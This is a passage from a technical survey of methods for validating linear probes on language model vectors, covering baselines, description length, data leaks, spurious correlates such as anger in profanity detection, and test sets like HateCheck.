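Another control trains the probe on vectors from a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe still predicted 96.3% of parts of speech correctly, within one percentage point of its accuracy on the trained layers. A random network mixes information from neighbouring words without necessarily destroying it, and for most words, knowing the word is nearly enough to predict its tag.

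An untrained encoder can also be too weak a baseline. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose developers published many intermediate versions. The probes distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their accuracy averaged 59% across layers before the model had any training and about 95% after 4,000 training steps. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 86%, so the probes on the trained model beat it by only about 9 points, compared with about 36 points over the untrained model.

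### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both how accurate a probe becomes and how easily it learns the labels. They imagine a sender who has the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors, and they count the bits the sender needs to transmit the labels.

In the "online" version, the sender transmits the first block of t₁ labels without a probe, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits for K classes. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on this block. The sender uses the probe's predicted probabilities to encode the next block, which takes −log₂(probability of the correct label) bits for each sentence. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process for the next block.

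Suppose there are 160 sentences, half of them profane, and the probe's predictions improve as follows:

| Sentences sent | Probability given to the correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.5 (no probe yet) | 10.0 |
| 11–20 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| 21–40 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 41–80 | 0.90 | 6.1 |
| 81–160 | 0.95 | 5.9 |

The total code length is 33.5 bits, compared with 160 bits without a probe. With shuffled labels, it would average at least about 160 bits. The code length summarises the whole learning curve in one number, which is small when a probe can learn the labels from a few examples.

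Description length can identify a random task when accuracy doesn't. On ELMo's word vectors, before any context is added, a neural network probe labelled 93.7% of the real tags and 96.3% of the random ones correctly. The description length, measured with an online code, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these vectors. Accuracy was higher on the random task for eight of them, but the code was never shorter for that task. Description length also separated trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy did. Using untrained layers lowered part-of-speech accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7% but lengthened the code from 192 to 294 kilobits.

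With few examples and many coordinates, the code length depends heavily on how confident the probe is. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.001 adds about 10 bits, as much as guessing at 50% on ten examples. LDA and unpenalised logistic regression often produce such extreme probabilities when examples are scarce, so a probe with good accuracy can still have a longer code length than guessing.

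### What the words alone reveal

Profane sentences usually contain swear words, so a probe that detects only those words can pass every control described so far. It will do well on held-out sentences, beat shuffled labels and have a short code. Testing for this requires a classifier that gets only the text, with the same training sentences and folds as the probe.

The usual version counts how often each word occurs in a sentence, gives rare words more weight (TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. Counting sequences of three to five characters instead can link "shitty" to "bullshit". Sentence length alone is also worth trying because it takes little effort.

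*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared all of these with probes for harmful requests. The training data were the 450 prompts of XSTest, in which safe prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" share alarming words with unsafe ones such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each with safe prompts and their unsafe counterparts, and tested on one group at a time. A further test used prompts from OR-Bench, some toxic and some that only sound harmful. The table gives AUROC, which for the probes is a range across four models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

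| Input to the classifier | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Number of characters | 0.508 | – |
| Single words | 0.679 | – |
| Words and word pairs | 0.680 | – |
| Sequences of 3–5 characters | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Language model's vectors | 0.878–0.931 | 0.669–0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier, and they scored higher in every group for every model. On OR-Bench, the lead was 0.20 for the largest model but only 0.03 to 0.11 for the other three. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sounded harmful but were harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they seem to react partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. Tsatsos cites work by Wang and colleagues in which word counts detected malicious inputs as well as probes did. The size of a probe's lead therefore depends on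 how closely the negatives resemble the positives, and one test set is not enough to measure it.

Word counts are a weak baseline when training examples are few. If "bollocks" doesn't occur in the training sentences, a word-count classifier has no weight for it, while a language model's vectors may place it near other swear words. If the probe beats the baseline for this reason, the result is evidence that the vectors group similar words, but not that they represent anything about how the sentence uses those words.

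Two other baselines are harder to beat. One is a ready-made list of swear words, which needs no training. The other is an average of fixed word vectors, such as GloVe's. These vectors group similar words but ignore context, much like Pimentel and colleagues' control function. On toxic comments, averaged GloVe vectors came within five points of BERT.

Reblitz-Richardson required a probe to beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points on 200 pairs in which the verb stays the same and a milder word changes the moral meaning. In one pair, someone lies to their parents to "protect" or "humiliate" a younger brother. Word counts reached 63% on these pairs, compared with 86% on the pairs with openly moral verbs. A probe on the best layer of the fully trained model reached 86% on the milder pairs, so it passed by 23 points over word counts.

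The pairs came in four types, based on what the changed word described, such as a motive or a consequence. Reblitz-Richardson also trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no changed words with the others. The probe was 85% accurate, compared with 60% for word counts.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model infers moral value from context. The result rules out a probe that memorised the changed words, but a probe that detected pleasant words could also do fairly well on a new type, since "protect", "safe" and "innocent" are pleasanter than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty". Word counts can't test this, because they treat every new word as unrelated to the old ones. Averaged fixed word vectors would have been a better comparison.

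A fixed margin of 10 points is also impossible to meet when the baseline scores above 90%. If a list of swear words labels 93% of test sentences correctly, a probe can beat it by at most 7 points. The test set then needs harder sentences that use a listed word inoffensively, such as "the vet examined the bitch and her puppies".

When the probe's lead over the text-only classifier is small, the sentences on which they disagree are the most informative. Suppose that on 200 test sentences, only the probe is right on 16, only the text-only classifier is right on 6, both are right on 170, and both are wrong on 8. The accuracies are then 93% and 88%. If the classifiers were equally good, the 22 disagreements would split at least this unevenly about 5% of the time, so this five-point lead is only moderate evidence that the probe is better.

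### Two leaks

All these comparisons fail if information about the test sentences gets into training, as happens when a minimal pair is split between the training and test sets. In the spherical example with 768 coordinates, ten training sentences per class and class means 4 apart, the average test sentence scores about 8 on the correct side of the boundary when there is no leak.

Now suppose that the training set contains the neutral version of a profane test sentence. That version makes up a tenth of the neutral mean, and its vector is nearly identical to the test sentence's. This moves the test sentence's score by about 768/10 = 77 towards "neutral", so a difference-in-means probe almost always misclassifies it. The effect is milder with real vectors, but a random five-fold split of sentences puts the other member of the pair in training for about 80% of test sentences. An easily readable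 concept can then seem to be missing. This overlap can also produce a false success if someone reverses the labels whenever accuracy is below 50%, since 20% accuracy then becomes 80%.

Near-copies with the same label, such as retweets, have the opposite effect and inflate accuracy.

Choosing the best layer by its test score also leaks test information and biases the score upward, just as choosing the best of several cross-validated settings does. If none of the 32 layers contained the concept and their errors were independent, the best layer's accuracy on 40 test sentences would still average about 66%.

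Frank's topic results are for the layer with the best test score in each model. For six of the eight models, the average over a range of middle and later layers fixed in advance was within 6 points of the best layer's score. The gap was larger for GLM-4, where the average was 78.8% and the best layer scored 94.8%, and for Phi-4-mini, where they were 83.3% and 99.0%. Part of these two gaps may reflect real differences between layers, because both models' best layers were outside the fixed range, but we can't tell from these results how much comes from choosing the layer by its test score.

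Tsatsos avoided this leak by choosing the layer within the training groups. For each of the eight test groups, Tsatsos trained a simple difference-in-means classifier at each layer on six of the other seven groups and tested it on the seventh, rotating through all seven, then used the layer with the best average score on the test group. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the chosen layer varied between 27 and 45 across test groups, so a claim that the concept is located in one particular layer would have been unreliable.

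### A checklist for a profanity probe

The table applies these controls to a probe trained on 50 pairs of profane and neutral sentences, using averaged BERT vectors. The train/test split comes first because a leak there would make the other results unreliable. Of the remaining controls, the comparison with words alone is usually the most informative, so it should come next if time is short.

| Control | What to do | Warning sign |
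|---|---|---|
| Split | Keep both halves of a pair, and all near-copies, in one fold. Repeat with whole swear words held out. | Accuracy is far below 50%, or drops sharply on unseen swear words. |
| Layer and penalty | Choose them within the training folds. | The choice changes a lot between folds, or one layer does much better than its neighbours. |
| Permutation test | Swap labels within pairs 1,000 times and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. | Swapped labels often score as high as the real ones. |
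| Length | Train a classifier on sentence length alone. | It comes close to the probe. |
| Control task | Assign swear words to two random groups and test on new sentences containing the same words. | The probe learns the groups about as well as it learns profanity. |
| Untrained encoder | Use the same BERT architecture with random weights. | Accuracy falls by only a few points. |
| Description length | Compare the code for the real labels with the codes for swapped labels. | The codes are about equally long. |
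| Words alone | Try a swear-word list, character counts and averaged fixed word vectors on the same test sentences. | The probe's lead could easily be chance. |
| Hard cases | Add harmless uses of swear words, and insults with disguised spelling. | The probe fails on the same sentences as the word list. |

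## When the probe learns something that accompanies the concept

If most of the profane sentences in both the training and test sets are angry, a profanity probe can pass almost every check in that table while detecting anger instead of profanity.

Anger is only one of the things that can accompany profanity. If the profane sentences come from game chat and the neutral ones from Wikipedia, the classes also differ in platform, topic, length and the writers' dialect, and a probe could score well by detecting any of these.

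### Calm swearing and angry clean text

Suppose each sentence vector has two coordinates. The first averages 1 for sentences with swearing and −1 for sentences without it. The second averages 2 for angry sentences and −2 for calm ones, so anger is twice as prominent as swearing. Each coordinate has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the sentences contain swearing, and 90% of those are angry, compared with 10% of the rest.

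On the anger coordinate, the profane mean is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 and the neutral mean is −1.6. The mean difference is (2, 3.2), so a difference-in-means probe gives anger more weight than swearing. A typical calm profane sentence, at (1, −2), scores 2 − 6.4 = −4.4, so the probe labels it neutral. A typical angry clean sentence, at (−1, 2), scores 4.4, so the probe labels it profane.

LDA divides each difference by the variance within the classes, which is 0.25 for swearing and 1.69 for anger. This gives weights of 8 for swearing and 1.9 for anger, and the calm profane sentence scores about 4.2.

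| Probe | Angry swearing and calm clean text | Calm swearing and angry clean text | All sentences, same mix as in training | All sentences, anger unrelated to swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 100% | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| LDA | 99.8% | 85% | 98.3% | 92% |
| Swearing coordinate only | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

On the training mix, LDA is more accurate than the probe that ignores anger, because anger is evidence of swearing there. Relying on anger helps a detector used on the same platform, but it is a problem when the detector is used elsewhere or when the goal is to learn whether the vectors represent profanity.

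Small training sets make the problem worse. With ten profane sentences, there is a 35% chance that none of them is calm. If none of the neutral sentences is angry either, the training data can't show whether the labels refer to swearing or to anger.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) studied a similar set-up in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. The label agreed with an irrelevant attribute in 90% of the training examples, and the attribute's coordinate was five times as large as the relevant one. Logistic regression relied heavily on the attribute. An L2 penalty encourages this reliance because a large coordinate needs only a small weight to have a large effect on the score. Whitening the vectors before training removes that advantage. In the case that Holstege and colleagues solve exactly, the weights are the mean difference multiplied by the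 pseudo-inverse of the total covariance matrix, which is close to LDA.

They also tested whitening on real data. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. On MultiNLI, their only text dataset, it made no significant difference. Whitening helps when the correlate is more prominent than the concept, which may not be true of the negation words that act as the correlate in MultiNLI. Whitening doesn't remove the correlation, so LDA still gives anger some weight in the example above.

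### When the concept alone would be enough

In that example, the probe uses anger because the swearing coordinate is noisy. But a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when this can't improve its accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*.

Their proof is about the max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. It assumes three things:

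- The coordinates split cleanly into features of the concept and other features.
- The concept features alone separate the labels perfectly.
- Among the examples nearest to the ideal probe's boundary, the other features also separate the labels.

Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier always gives the other features some weight.

An example with four sentences shows why. Let the first coordinate measure profanity and the second anger, with profane sentences at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and neutral ones at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The ideal probe has weights (1, 0), and its nearest sentences, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are 1 away from the boundary. Changing the weights to (1, 1) increases that distance to 1.41 and reduces the distance of the other two sentences from 3 to 1.41. No other boundary is farther from its nearest sentence, so the max-margin classifier gives anger as much weight as profanity.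 It then labels a calm, mildly profane sentence at (1, −2) neutral, while the ideal probe would label it correctly.

The problem occurs in this example even though anger is equally common in both classes, so balancing the classes for anger does not always prevent it. A difference-in-means probe would avoid the problem here, because the difference between the class means is (4, 0).

The proof shows that the extra weight is not zero, but the weight could be tiny. The proof applies to many few-shot probes because they usually separate their training labels perfectly, and unpenalised logistic regression then approaches the max-margin direction.

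Experiments suggest that a feature that accompanies the concept can have a large effect on a probe's accuracy. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only pairs without negation words, so that the model would have no reason to represent negation. Then they trained a probe to detect negation words from the resulting vectors. When negation and contradiction were unrelated in the probe's data, its accuracy was about 50%, as expected if the vectors don't represent negation. Accuracy rose as they increased the share of examples on which the two labels agreed, because the probe was predicting negation from contradiction.

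Research on image models gives some idea of how often probes learn something that accompanies the concept. For *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then trained a second set of probes on the first set's mistakes. For horses, for example, they collected 50 images that the first probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to separate these from other images without horses. The second probes never saw their object in training, yet they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes.

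That comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because some of the wrongly flagged images may share real features of the object, such as four legs and a mane. But the method is easy to apply to text. Running a profanity probe on clean sentences and reading its first 50 false alarms takes little time and may reveal an unexpected correlate.

### Removing a concept with a faulty probe

Some methods use a probe to delete a concept from a model's vectors, for instance to stop a hiring model from using gender. Null-space projection trains a probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from every vector, and repeats both steps several times. If the direction is partly wrong, the projection damages other information.

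In the four-sentence example, removing the direction (1, 1) turns a vector (p, a) into ((p − a)/2, (a − p)/2). An angry profane sentence moves from (1, 1) to (0, 0), so its anger coordinate drops from 1 to 0, while an angry clean sentence stays at (−1, 1). A classifier that uses the second coordinate to detect anger now also depends on profanity.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers trained not to use the unwanted concept. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On MultiNLI, projection reduced its accuracy to chance at every level of correlation they tried except zero. On two collections of tweets, where the unwanted concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a test with artificial sentences, where the unwanted concept was sentence length, accuracy began to drop only after the classifier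 had become more dependent on length than it was at the start.

Adversarial removal trains the model so that a probe for the concept fails. On MultiNLI, it reduced the main classifier's reliance on negation words but did not eliminate it, and on the tweets it made no significant difference. The probe's accuracy stopped falling while it was still well above 50%, because the information needed for the main task still predicted the concept. A probe therefore can't show whether the removal is complete.

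The damage grew with the correlation, so one precaution is to train the removal probe on data in which the concept and the main task are uncorrelated. Kumar and colleagues also recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept, to check that nothing changes.

### Proficiency across nine collections of essays

Testing a probe on a new source can reveal that it relies on a correlate present throughout the old one. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well language learners write. They used vectors from seven embedding models and 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They first mixed all the collections and held out a fifth of the essays for testing, then held out one whole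 collection at a time.

The measure of agreement with the official grades was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

| | Essays from the same collections | Essays from an unseen collection |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Text, sentence and word length only | 0.446 | 0.336 |
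| Probe's lead | 0.141 | 0.043 |

Of the 806 Italian essays, 804 are graded B1 or lower, while all but one of the 488 essays in one English collection are graded B1 or higher. A probe can therefore rule out the upper levels by detecting that an essay is in Italian, regardless of how well it is written.

But shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. The collections were graded in different ways. In one, the level came from the course a student attended, and in another it came from comparisons by crowd workers. Even a perfect measure of proficiency would therefore not match some of these grades. Five of the nine held-out collections were also in a language missing from the training data, so the test can't separate the effect of a new collection from the effect of a new language.

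Some of what the probes learned did transfer to unseen collections. The best linear probe on E5-Large, one of the smaller models, reached 0.520 there, well above the 0.336 from length alone. Nonlinear probes also lost accuracy, so the failure is not specific to linear ones.

### Medical truth across style, specialty and exam

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) varied one factor at a time in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, a clinician's notes and casual internet language. Penalised logistic regression probes, applied to vectors from four open models with two to eight billion parameters, classified the answers as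 correct or wrong.

The probes trained on textbook prose had an average AUROC of 0.775 on new questions in the same style.

| What changed | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.031 |
| Writing style | 0.095 |
| Exam: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The specialty result is encouraging because the probes were trained on seven specialties and tested on eight others. On 84 questions that real patients had posted online, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, but only 0.606 and 0.542 on the smaller ones.

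The order of the middle two rows is less certain. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each style by its test score. With other rules for choosing the layer, the drop for style ranged from 0.080 to 0.160, so it could be larger than the drop for MMLU-medical.

On MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, the probes were barely better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting 100 of these questions in the format of MedQA made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561). Mishra and colleagues conclude by elimination that the cause is probably how the exam's wrong answers were written. Another possible cause is that the models could answer fewer of these questions correctly, in which case their vectors would contain less information about which answers were correct.

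When the style changed, the difference-in-means probe's score dropped slightly less than logistic regression's (0.075 against 0.095), and the probe did clearly better on clinicians' notes. This fits Marks and Tegmark's decision to use the plain mean difference on new datasets.

### Test sets that separate profanity from its correlates

*HateCheck*, by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), is the most useful collection for testing a profanity probe. It has 3,728 short English test cases in 29 categories, written to find specific weaknesses in hate speech detectors. The cases are labeled as hateful or not, so someone testing for profanity has to relabel them. For example, "F*cking hell, what a day" is profane but not hateful, so its label changes from negative to positive.

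| Case | Test set | A probe that fails may be detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing without hostility | HateCheck, harmless profanity (100 cases) | Anger or hostility |
| Insults without swear words, such as "You make me sick" | HateCheck, abuse of individuals (65) | Anger or hostility |
| Hate without swear words | ToxiGen, the Implicit Hate Corpus, or HateCheck's threats and derogatory statements (833) | Hostility, or the groups named |
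| Ambiguous words, such as "I had this queer feeling" | HateCheck, harmless homonyms of slurs (30) | The word regardless of its meaning |
| Reclaimed slurs | HateCheck (81), or MultiPRIDE for Italian and Spanish | The word regardless of who uses it |
| Quoted hate | HateCheck, criticism that quotes hate (173) | The quoted words regardless of the speaker's attitude |
| Dialect | TwitterAAE | African American English |

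The correct labels for two of these cases, the reclaimed slur and the quoted swear word, depend on the definition of profanity. A probe that flags them is right if profanity means the presence of certain words, but wrong if it means offensive use. The labelling rules need to specify the definition before these cases can be used to test the probe.

HateCheck's quotations are mostly hateful statements without swear words, so they don't test quoted swearing. An easy substitute is to turn its harmless sentences with profanity into quotations, as in "My boss said 'f*cking hell, what a day'", and pair each with a version that quotes something without swear words.

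Good results on one category of sentence don't guarantee good results on another, as Röttger and colleagues' tests of older detectors show. Google's Perspective correctly classified 100% of the hateful sentences with profanity and 98% of the harmless sentences with profanity, so it wasn't treating every swear word as hate. But it correctly classified only 28% of the reclaimed slurs and 16% of the quoted hate. Classifying reclaimed slurs may require information that isn't in the sentence, such as who wrote it. However, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) reports that adding users' profile descriptions to a BERT model did not significantly improve results on MultiPRIDE.

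Thirty test cases allow only a rough check on ambiguous words. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes vocabularies that list both the offensive and the harmless meanings of each term, which would help in writing more cases. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) includes both hateful and harmless profanity in German and Arabic, the languages of the 2021 profanity study, but leaves out homonyms and reclaimed slurs.

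TwitterAAE contains 59.2 million tweets with an estimate of whether the author writes African American English. The estimate is rough because it comes partly from the words in the tweets. The dataset has no profanity labels, so a researcher would need to label a sample from each dialect and compare how often the probe flags clean tweets as profane.

Twitch's AutoMod, the live-streaming platform's moderation tool, shows what can happen when a product relies on a correlate. It isn't a linear probe, but Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested it from the outside with over 107,000 messages in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*. With its hate filters at their strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages. The researchers then took 110 hateful messages without slurs that it had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. AutoMod caught all 110, which is the strongest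 evidence that it relies on slurs. It also flagged at least 89.5% of harmless sentences that used sensitive terms to educate or encourage.

### Remedies and what they cost

A crossed design includes every combination of the concept and the correlate. In the first example, these are angry swearing, calm swearing, angry clean text and calm clean text. With equal numbers of each, swearing and clean text have the same mean on the anger coordinate, and both LDA and the difference-in-means probe give anger no weight.

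The difficulty is finding enough examples of the rare combinations. Suppose there are 50 profane sentences, 45 angry and 5 calm, and 50 neutral sentences, 5 angry and 45 calm. Keeping only five of each combination leaves ten sentences per class. Keeping all the sentences and weighting the combinations equally is better, but the class means are then only as precise as those from 18 sentences per class. In the earlier spherical example, 18 sentences per class give an accuracy of 79%, compared with 73% for ten and 88% for 50. Writing 20 more calm profane sentences may therefore be more useful than collecting 100 more angry ones.

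Minimal pairs are an easy way to get a crossed design. Anything both halves of a pair share cancels out, including correlates nobody has listed, so it doesn't matter if 90% of the pairs are angry. But removing a swear word often makes a sentence calmer. If this happens in three pairs out of ten, the difference-in-means weights in the first example become (2, 1.2), and the probe again misses typical calm swearing. Annotators can check for this by rating the anger of each half separately. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) similarly tests generated sentences separately for obscene language and for hate.

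HateCheck already includes both hateful and harmless sentences, with and without profanity. Its hateful sentences with profanity can be compared with those without, since both name a group. Its harmless sentences with profanity are better compared with complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". If they were compared with neutral statements about groups, a probe could separate the two sets by the group names alone.

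Testing on a whole category left out of training, such as a platform or a type of profanity, requires no extra labels, but the results are imprecise. With 100 sentences split evenly across four platforms, each test has only 25 sentences, so an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 61–91%. Results should include AUROC as well as accuracy, because the best threshold can differ a lot between sources. For one of Mishra and colleagues' models, the best threshold on the probe's estimated probability ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles.

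With a fixed number of labels, training on several sources leaves fewer labels for each. It can also create a new shortcut if one source has mostly profane sentences and another mostly neutral ones, so each source needs both classes in similar proportions. When Mishra and colleagues trained on all four styles with the same number of questions, AUROC rose by an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook styles and fell by at most 0.03 on textbook prose. But training on patients' language alone did about as well across all four styles (0.728 against 0.729), so one well-chosen source may be enough.

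Reporting accuracy by subgroup requires enough test sentences in each subgroup, but no change to the probe. With 20 calm profane sentences, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 58–92%. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on each side takes roughly 60 sentences, or 240 for the four combinations of anger and swearing. When labels are scarce, most should go to the rare combinations, because the overall accuracy already shows how well the probe does on angry swearing and calm clean text.

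## From a readable concept to one the model represents and uses

Even if a profanity probe passes every control and also works on calm swearing and angry clean text, profanity may account for little of the variation in the vectors. It also may not have a single direction of its own, and the model may not use it when producing text.

### How much of the vector a concept accounts for

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can be accurate even on a network that has learned nothing. In a network with random weights, each output coordinate is an arbitrary nonlinear function of the input, and a weighted sum of enough coordinates can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. Rahimi and Recht (2007) show that, for any nonzero error, a random network with enough coordinates almost certainly supports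 a linear probe with a smaller error.

An accurate probe is therefore compatible with two very different kinds of vector. In a "linear world model", as Kutluozen and colleagues call it, the vector consists mostly of the probed concepts:

f(x) = Wz + μ + ε

Here z lists the concept values for input x, W and μ are fixed, and the remainder ε is small and uncorrelated with z. Alternatively, ε could account for most of the vector's variation, and a probe could still recover z.

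They propose three measurements to tell the two apart. A probe's usual R² is the share of a concept's variance that a linear formula can predict from the vector. The first measurement, reverse predictivity, uses a reverse R², the share of the vector's variance that a linear formula can predict from the concepts. A single concept can't account for more of the vector's variance than the largest principal component does, so they also divide the reverse R² by that limit. The second, spectral concentration, is the share of the leading components' variance that the concepts predict. The third is whether a probe trained on one kind of input works on another. Low scores rule out a linear world model, but a model without one could still score high.

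The table shows the first two measurements for two examples from earlier sections, both with 768 coordinates and equally common classes. In the first, every direction has a variance of 1 within each class, and the class means are 4 apart. In the second, one coordinate is always 0.1 for profane sentences and −0.1 for neutral ones, while the other 767 are irrelevant and have a variance of 1.

| | Class means 4 apart | One small coordinate |
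|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Reverse R² | 0.5% | 0.001% |
| Reverse R² as a share of its limit | 80% | 1% |
| Spectral concentration | 80% | 0% |

When the class means are 4 apart, profanity accounts for little of the total variance but produces the largest single component. With the small coordinate, the probe classifies perfectly even though profanity is negligible by every measure.

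Kutluozen and colleagues tested the measurements on a problem with a known answer. Each input was a point in a square, given by two numbers. They passed these through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a small neural network, and a probe had to recover the two numbers from the network's output vector. Some networks had random weights. The others had learned to report the two numbers, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These are the results for 1,024 coordinates:

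| Network | R² of the probe | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with strong weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Weight decay pushes the two numbers into the directions with the most variance, because reading a number from a direction with little variance takes large weights, which weight decay penalizes. The network trained without weight decay did its task just as well, though about a fifth of its variance was unrelated to that task. A network can therefore use a concept fully even when the concept isn't related to nearly all of its variance. The transfer test distinguished random from trained networks only at small and moderate sizes.

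Pretrained vision models fell between the two extremes. On cartoon scenes, a probe on Meta's DINOv3 predicted the positions of people and animals with an R² of 0.88, while a tuned probe on the same architecture with random weights reached 0.66. Reverse R² differed much more in relative terms, at 0.18 for DINOv3 and 0.02 for random weights. On photographs of faces, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36% of the limit, compared with 7% to 11% for random weights. A probe can be more accurate even when the concept takes up less of the vector. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher probe R² than the smallest (0.914 against 0.855) but a lower reverse R² (0.169 against 0.257).

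The reverse R² can also be misleading. On two standard sets of artificial images, the random networks scored higher than the pretrained ones, even though probes did worse on the random networks. Their vectors varied along very few directions, which left little room for unrelated variation.

None of these models is a language model. The closest evidence for text is the PCA test by Abdelwahab and colleagues, in which a substantial part of each concept lay outside the 80 largest components at a middle layer. A low reverse R² for profanity would be unsurprising, since a sentence vector also has to represent topic, grammar and much else. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect general-purpose models to be linear world models of any particular list of concepts.

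### One direction or several

A linear probe has one weight vector, so training it always gives one direction, even if the model represents the concept as several separate features. Suppose the concept is profanity, and neutral sentences have the vector (0, 0), sentences with expletives (2, 0) and sentences with insults (0, 2). A probe with the score x₁ + x₂ − 1 labels all of them correctly. Its direction is (1, 1), although expletives lie along the first axis and insults along the second. A probe trained only on insults and neutral sentences would use just the second coordinate and miss every expletive. Training on one kind of profanity and testing on another can therefore reveal separate features that overall accuracy doesn't show.

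Probes can also find different directions because of sampling noise. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten logistic regression probes on vectors from a small Gemma model, each on a separate set of 500 examples. The average cosine similarity between the probes' weights was only 0.25. These differences must come from the examples, because logistic regression with an L2 penalty has only one minimum. This rules out one of the paper's explanations, that training ended in different local minima. The low similarity doesn't show that toxicity has ten directions. In the example with class means 4 apart, two probes trained on 100 sentences per class have a similarity of about 0.5 even though there is only one true direction. If the similarity rises towards 1 with more data, noise was the cause.

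A concept might also need a curved boundary. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) compared a linear classifier with a neural network with one hidden layer. Both predicted attributes such as the gender of the person in a biography or the group that a hateful post attacks, using averaged vectors from 11 model families, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. Across all pairs of results, the linear classifier was slightly but significantly better.

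The near-tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because both classifiers were almost perfect on two of the eight datasets and poor on the two hate speech datasets that label only the groups under attack. On those two, the linear classifier's area under the precision–recall curve was between 0.08 and 0.31, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Both classifiers may have done badly there because of inconsistent labels or missing information.

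The neural network did better on Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with 10 to 20 times as many training examples as either of those hate datasets. Its lead was at most 0.09 for any family of models, but it persisted when Schröder and colleagues tested the classifiers on other datasets, so the network hadn't simply overfitted. With small training sets, the linear classifier is the sensible default. But comparing the two classifiers doesn't show how many directions represent a concept. In the example with expletives and insults, a linear classifier would do as well as any network even though there are two separate features.

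*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that can find several directions for one concept. It trains a nonlinear predictor on the vectors, then measures, at each training example, which small changes to the vector would change the prediction most. It averages these sensitivities into a matrix, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions that most affect the predictions. The method then retrains the predictor with more weight on those directions and repeats these steps.

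Using a single layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, this predictor detected hallucinated answers in the HaluEval benchmark with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for logistic regression. It beat logistic regression by 2 to 11 points on three other tests. The largest gap came when Beaglehole and colleagues took directions learned from answers to questions and applied them to more general text. Part of that gap may reflect a badly placed threshold, since linear regression was only 3.4 points behind the predictor on that test.

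### Erasing a concept to see whether the model needs it

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to edit its vectors while it is running and see whether its output changes. Editing the sentence vectors from Hahn and colleagues' profanity study wouldn't change BERT's output, because those vectors are averages of BERT's token vectors, and BERT doesn't use the averages. Researchers would have to edit the token vectors at an earlier layer, before the remaining layers process them.

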